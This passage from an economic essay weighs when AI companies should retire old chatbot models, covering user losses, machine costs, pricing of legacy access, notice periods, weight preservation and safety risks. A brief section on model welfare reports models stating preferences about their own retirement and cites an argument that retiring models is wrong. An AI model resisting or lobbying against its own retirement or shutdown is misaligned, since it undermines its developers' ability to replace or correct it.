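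The loss, a, is what remains after people have switched to the best replacement they can find. Even a model that hardly anyone uses needs some extra machines, m, because enough machines have to hold it in memory to answer at any moment, with spares for busy hours and breakdowns. The value of h is the rent on a machine if the company can easily rent more, and otherwise what the machine would be worth to users of newer models, which may be much more. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's running list of retirements, gives capacity for new releases as the reason for retiring old models.

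In the table, F is $200,000 a month and the model needs 50 extra machines. All the figures are hypothetical, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its own.

| Users who would lose | Average monthly loss | Total loss | Value of each machine | Cost of keeping the model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10 | $1.0 million | $10,000 | $0.7 million | Keep |
| 100,000 | $5 | $0.5 million | $10,000 | $0.7 million | Retire |
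| 100,000 | $10 | $1.0 million | $30,000 | $1.7 million | Retire |
| 800,000 | $1 | $0.8 million | $10,000 | $0.7 million | Keep |
| 10,000 | $100 | $1.0 million | $10,000 | $0.7 million | Keep |

A usage count would give the model with 800,000 users 80 times the weight of the one with 10,000, but users would lose more if the second were retired. A shortage of machines can also reverse a decision even if users want the same things, as the first and third rows show. Outsiders who argue about whether OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o therefore lack good figures for both sides of the inequality.

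The answer can change as people leave, so falling usage is a good reason to redo the calculation. But usage can fall much faster than the total loss from retiring the model. Suppose that half of the 100,000 users in the first row would lose $2 a month and the other half $18. If the first half choose to move to a newer model, usage falls by 50%, but the total loss falls by only 10%, to $900,000 a month, and the company should still keep the model.

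Old models can also substitute for one another. Suppose 50,000 people like models A and B about equally. Losing one would cost each of them $2 a month, and losing both would cost each of them $20. Each model costs the company $300,000 a month to keep. If the company assesses each model while the other is still available, it finds that retiring either would cost users $100,000 a month, so it retires both. Users then lose $1 million a month, while the company saves $600,000. If it had reassessed B after retiring A, it would have found that losing B would cost users another $900,000 a month, and would have kept it.

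### Whether newer models are real substitutes

In place of GPT-4o, OpenAI offered settings that included base styles such as Friendly and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If these settings had reproduced what people liked about GPT-4o, those people would have lost almost nothing.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o and with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. Another AI system scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

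| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, all conversations | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No (p = 0.115) |
| Empathy, mental health only | 8.80 | 8.92 | 8.91 | Yes (p = 0.023) |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The only significant difference in empathy is tiny and favors the newer models. The differences in safety are larger. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 on the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at declining to give advice that should come from a professional.

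These scores are some evidence against the claim that GPT-4o was more empathetic in general, but the test was limited. All the models averaged nearly 9 out of 10 for empathy, so the scale left little room for a better model to score higher. The researchers had no human ratings to compare with the AI judge's, and their company sells the scoring tool. They also tested two small models rather than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had said most users now chose.

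The scripted users sent the same messages whatever the model replied, and had no shared history with it. The test didn't measure GPT-4o's sense of humor, its prose style or its way of keeping a story going, any of which could have been a loss to someone who had spent a year writing a novel with it. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent than GPT-5-mini and that people remembered its best moments. This may be right, but GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63), and o4-mini's varied most.

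A company could run a more relevant test with the people who object to a retirement. It would randomly assign each of them the old model or its replacement for a few weeks, without saying which, and let them keep their settings and past conversations. Then it would ask how satisfied they were and how much they would need to be paid to keep using that model. If the two groups gave similar answers, most of the loss they expected would come from habit or from knowing that the old model was going away. People who know the old model well may recognize it, but that would show that the replacement is not a perfect copy.

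Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to try newer models as soon as the company announces a retirement, turn on memory, and have Claude write instructions for itself based on conversations they enjoyed. It acknowledges that these methods "can only go so far" in reproducing a particular model.

### Why a company may retire a model that is worth keeping

The users who lose most from a model's retirement may keep their subscriptions, so a company that looks only at revenue has little reason to care about their loss.

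The economist A. Michael Spence analyzed this problem in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). Suppose a company has x customers and is considering a small improvement in quality. If it wants to keep the same number of customers, it can raise its price only by the amount that the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one who is closest to leaving. Its extra revenue and its customers' total benefit are therefore:

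extra revenue = x × value to the marginal customer

total benefit = x × value to the average customer

A company will provide too little quality if its average customer values an improvement more than its marginal customer does, and too much if the marginal customer values it more.

Suppose a service has 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, and 10,000 of them are devoted to an old model that the other 90,000 don't use. The subscription is worth $120 a month to each of the 10,000 with the model and $40 without it. Retiring the model costs them $800,000 a month, but none of them cancels, because the subscription is still worth more than they pay for it. If the model costs $700,000 a month to keep, the company saves that amount by retiring it, but the combined benefit to the company and its subscribers falls by $100,000 a month.

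Now suppose the company uses the same machines for a new model that attracts 50,000 subscribers, each of whom values the service at $21. They pay $20, so the company collects about 95% of the value it creates for them. Keeping the old model would have preserved $80 a month in value for each devoted user but brought in no extra revenue from them. A company that follows revenue will therefore favor people who are deciding whether to subscribe over people who would have stayed anyway.

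The economist Joel Waldfogel argued in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) that markets serve people with unusual tastes only if enough of them want a product to cover the fixed cost of making it. He was responding to Milton Friedman, who had praised markets because shoppers, unlike voters, can each get the color of tie they want. In *Preference Externalities* (2003), Waldfogel examined US radio, where black and white listeners tended to prefer different formats. A larger black population led to more listening among black people, because stations could afford to serve them, but a larger white population did little for black listeners and may have harmed them.

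Users of an old model are in the same position. They benefit from one another's company because each helps to justify the fixed cost.

### Charging devoted users more

Higher prices can sometimes save a model. Suppose that it costs $700,000 a month to keep, and that 2,000 people would pay $200 a month for it, 8,000 would pay $50 and 90,000 would pay $5. The model is worth $1.25 million a month to them in total, but no single price covers the cost:

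| Monthly price | Buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2,000 | $400,000 |
| $50 | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| $5 | 100,000 | $500,000 |

The company could offer unlimited use for $200 and limited use for $50. If everyone in the first two groups bought the version meant for them, the company would collect $800,000. But some heavy users would be tempted by the cheaper version. If limited use is worth $80 to them, they would gain $30 by buying that version, so the company can charge at most $170 for unlimited use. That still brings in $740,000, which is enough.

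This solution needs a limit that matters to heavy users but makes little difference to everyone else. It also works only for people who can pay. A company could reserve free or cheaper places for people who urgently need the old model and can't afford it, though somebody would have to verify their claims. Giving everyone equal voice credits would remove the advantage of wealth, but the cap on credits would prevent the people with the most to lose from showing how large their losses are.

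Charging devoted users as much as they would pay also rewards the company for making them attached. Charging only enough to cover the model's cost reduces that incentive. People whose subscription already included a model may see any extra charge as a penalty for trusting the company, especially if they were promised they could keep it, as GPT-4o's paying adult users were.

Users' payments may not cover the cost of keeping a model. If machines are so scarce that each is worth $30,000 a month to other users, keeping the model in this example costs $1.7 million. That is more than its users would pay under any pricing plan, so retiring it is the right decision by this calculation. Users' payments also don't compensate anyone else the model harms.

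### How Anthropic and OpenAI retire models

Neither company has published an estimate of what users would lose from a retirement. OpenAI usually explains retirements by citing usage and newer models, and Anthropic by citing capacity. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced the retirement of GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3 from ChatGPT, describing them as models with limited usage. Only paying users could access either model, and they had to enable it in their settings, so OpenAI had again restricted access to models before citing their low usage.

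In November, OpenAI gave about a month's notice that it would retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT. It began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users on July 9 and will retire GPT-5.6 on December 23, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, called it a popular model and reported that its fans found GPT-6.2 inferior. When a model is popular, even a mild loss for each user can add up to a large total. The best defense of such a retirement is that most users will soon be at least as happy with the replacement, which OpenAI could check by asking them again a few months later.

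OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026 and set October 14, less than six months later, as its last day in ChatGPT, Дорошенко reported on the Ukrainian site Gagadget. If adjusting to each new model costs a user the equivalent of $60, two retirements a year cost that user $120. Anthropic has historically announced the retirement of most models about a year after their release.

The length of notice varies a great deal:

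| Model and service | Announced | Last day | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5, ChatGPT | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, ChatGPT | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5, OpenAI's API | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 days |
| Last GPT-4o text versions, OpenAI's API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |
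| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and its recent notices have been at most a day or two longer. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only about two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o versions, with no reason in its list for the shorter period.

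Developers generally get more warning before OpenAI retires a model than people who use ChatGPT directly. This is partly reasonable, because a business may need months to test a replacement in its own software. But someone who uses a model for companionship or a long creative project may also need months, and has no sales contact at OpenAI to complain to.

### Keeping some access to a retired model

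A company can offer an old version only to existing users, as Luka did with Replika, its app for AI companions. In February 2023, Luka stopped the companions from engaging in erotic roleplay. Users said their companions had lost their personalities, and a Harvard Business School study that Keeman and Keeman cite found feelings of loss and betrayal. In March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that people who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the January 30 version.

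This rule helped the people who had lost something and kept new users from becoming attached to the old version. It also means the group with access can only shrink. Microsoft has a similar rule for businesses that use AI models on its cloud service. It limits a model to existing customers 12 months after launch and retires it at 18 months.

Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot and to developers on request, and it intends to grant those requests liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because of its unusual character, its interest to researchers and the affection that many users inside and outside the company felt for it.

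Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 available gave weight to strong preferences that usage figures would not have shown. But Anthropic didn't publish how many people wanted the model, how much they cared or what it would cost to keep. Its own employees' affection for Opus 3 may have counted for more than the equally strong feelings of users it never heard from. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models, and its deprecation list shows no continued access to models it has retired since.

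The options differ in cost and in what a company can learn from them:

| Option | Cost to the company | Who benefits | What uptake shows about preference intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid legacy access | Full cost, less what users pay | People who can afford it | Buyers value the model at the price or more |
| Existing users only | Full cost at first, perhaps less as people leave | People who already relied on the model | They like it enough to switch back |
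| Access on request | Nearly full cost, plus reviewing requests | People who hear about it and apply | The model is worth the trouble of applying |
| Longer notice | Full cost for the extra months | People who need time to adapt or finish a project | Who still uses the model near the end |
| Style settings | Low | People who mainly miss the tone | Very little, since a setting is free |
| Preserved weights | Storage and security | Nobody until the company restores access | Nothing |
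| Released weights | Little money, but a permanent loss of control | People with suitable hardware or a willing host | Payments to hosts show something, downloads very little |

Paid access is the most informative option if the company varies the price. It could offer the model to randomly chosen groups at $10, $20 and $40 a month and see how many people in each group buy it. The share who buy at $40 is a lower bound on the share who care that much, because others may care as much but have less money. Opus 3 comes with an ordinary subscription, so no one can tell from its usage whether anyone would pay more for it.

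OpenAI tells developers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after it is shut down. Under this arrangement the customer pays for the machines, which is fair to other users but impractical for one person who wants to chat. A group of users could share the cost if some organization bought the capacity for them.

An application process puts a burden on applicants, so it should be short. At $700,000 a month, extending GPT-4o's notice period from 15 days to 90 would have cost $1.75 million. The extra time would have helped someone who had to finish a book, but not someone who would miss the model just as much a year later.

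Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Preservation is cheap and makes it possible to restore a model when machines become less expensive. If the value of a machine in the earlier example fell from $10,000 to $4,000, the cost of serving the model would fall from $700,000 to $400,000, and the model in the second row of the first table would become worth keeping. However, some of its users would have moved on by then, and a promise to store a model doesn't commit a company to offering it again.

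Releasing the weights would let other organizations run the model without the developer's help. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, but these were new models for people who wanted to run AI on their own hardware, not a way to preserve a retired ChatGPT model. A large model needs hardware that few people own, so most users would still depend on a host that could cover its fixed costs. The developer also could not withdraw the weights if someone discovered a serious danger, or stop people from removing the safeguards. Licensing the model to one trusted host would avoid some of these risks, and the developer could end the license.

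### The models' own preferences

Some people would also count what a model itself prefers. Anthropic includes risks to model welfare among its reasons for caution about retiring models, but calls them the most speculative. It interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Tessera and Janus (2025) go much further, arguing in *On Deprecations* that retirement is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and nobody knows enough about models' moral status.

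Models' preferences about their own retirement are even harder to measure than users' preferences. The developer's training affects a model's statements about retirement, and Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias the model's answers. A company that doubts whether models have interests can still justify preserving their weights, because doing so costs little and keeps open the chance that users will get a model back.

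### The case for retirement

An old model can be dangerous as well as expensive. In the first row of the first table, 100,000 users would lose $1 million a month if the model were retired, and keeping it costs $700,000. Suppose it also causes one more death a year than its replacement would, and the company values preventing a death at $10 million, somewhat less than US regulators typically do. This adds about $833,000 a month to the cost of keeping the model, so retiring it becomes the better choice.

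A company could not reliably detect one extra death a year among 100,000 users, so it has to rely on tests and reports of individual cases. GPT-4o's low scores in the early turns of the self-harm conversation are a reason for concern, even if its caution about giving advice was an advantage. Retiring a model can also harm someone in distress who loses a source of support and doesn't replace it. The relevant figure is the difference between the risk of keeping the model available and the risk of retiring it.

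Lawsuits give a company another reason to retire a model. Once the company knows that users have been seriously harmed, keeping the model unchanged may be hard to defend in court. This legal risk is bad for the company, and also for others insofar as it reflects real injuries. A company that counts both the injuries and the full damages it might have to pay for them counts the same harm twice.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself evidence of a problem, because the model catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. This is a reason to investigate the attachment, but it can't be enough to justify retirement. People also campaign to save good libraries and good teachers, and the same argument would make the strength of any preference a reason to ignore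 it.

Focusing on fewer models is a more ordinary reason to retire old ones, but often a good one. OpenAI told developers in a 2026 email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that retiring older models would improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. Engineers who maintain ten models have less time to fix faults in any of them, and a new safeguard may need separate tests on each. Hiding old models in a settings menu makes the choice simpler for most people but doesn't save any of that work.

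Safety also complicates the most attractive compromise, which is to keep a model only for people who pay extra or apply. Those who remain will be the most attached, and they may include the people the model is most likely to harm. The company would need to check on this small group more carefully than on its ordinary users, at a higher cost per person.
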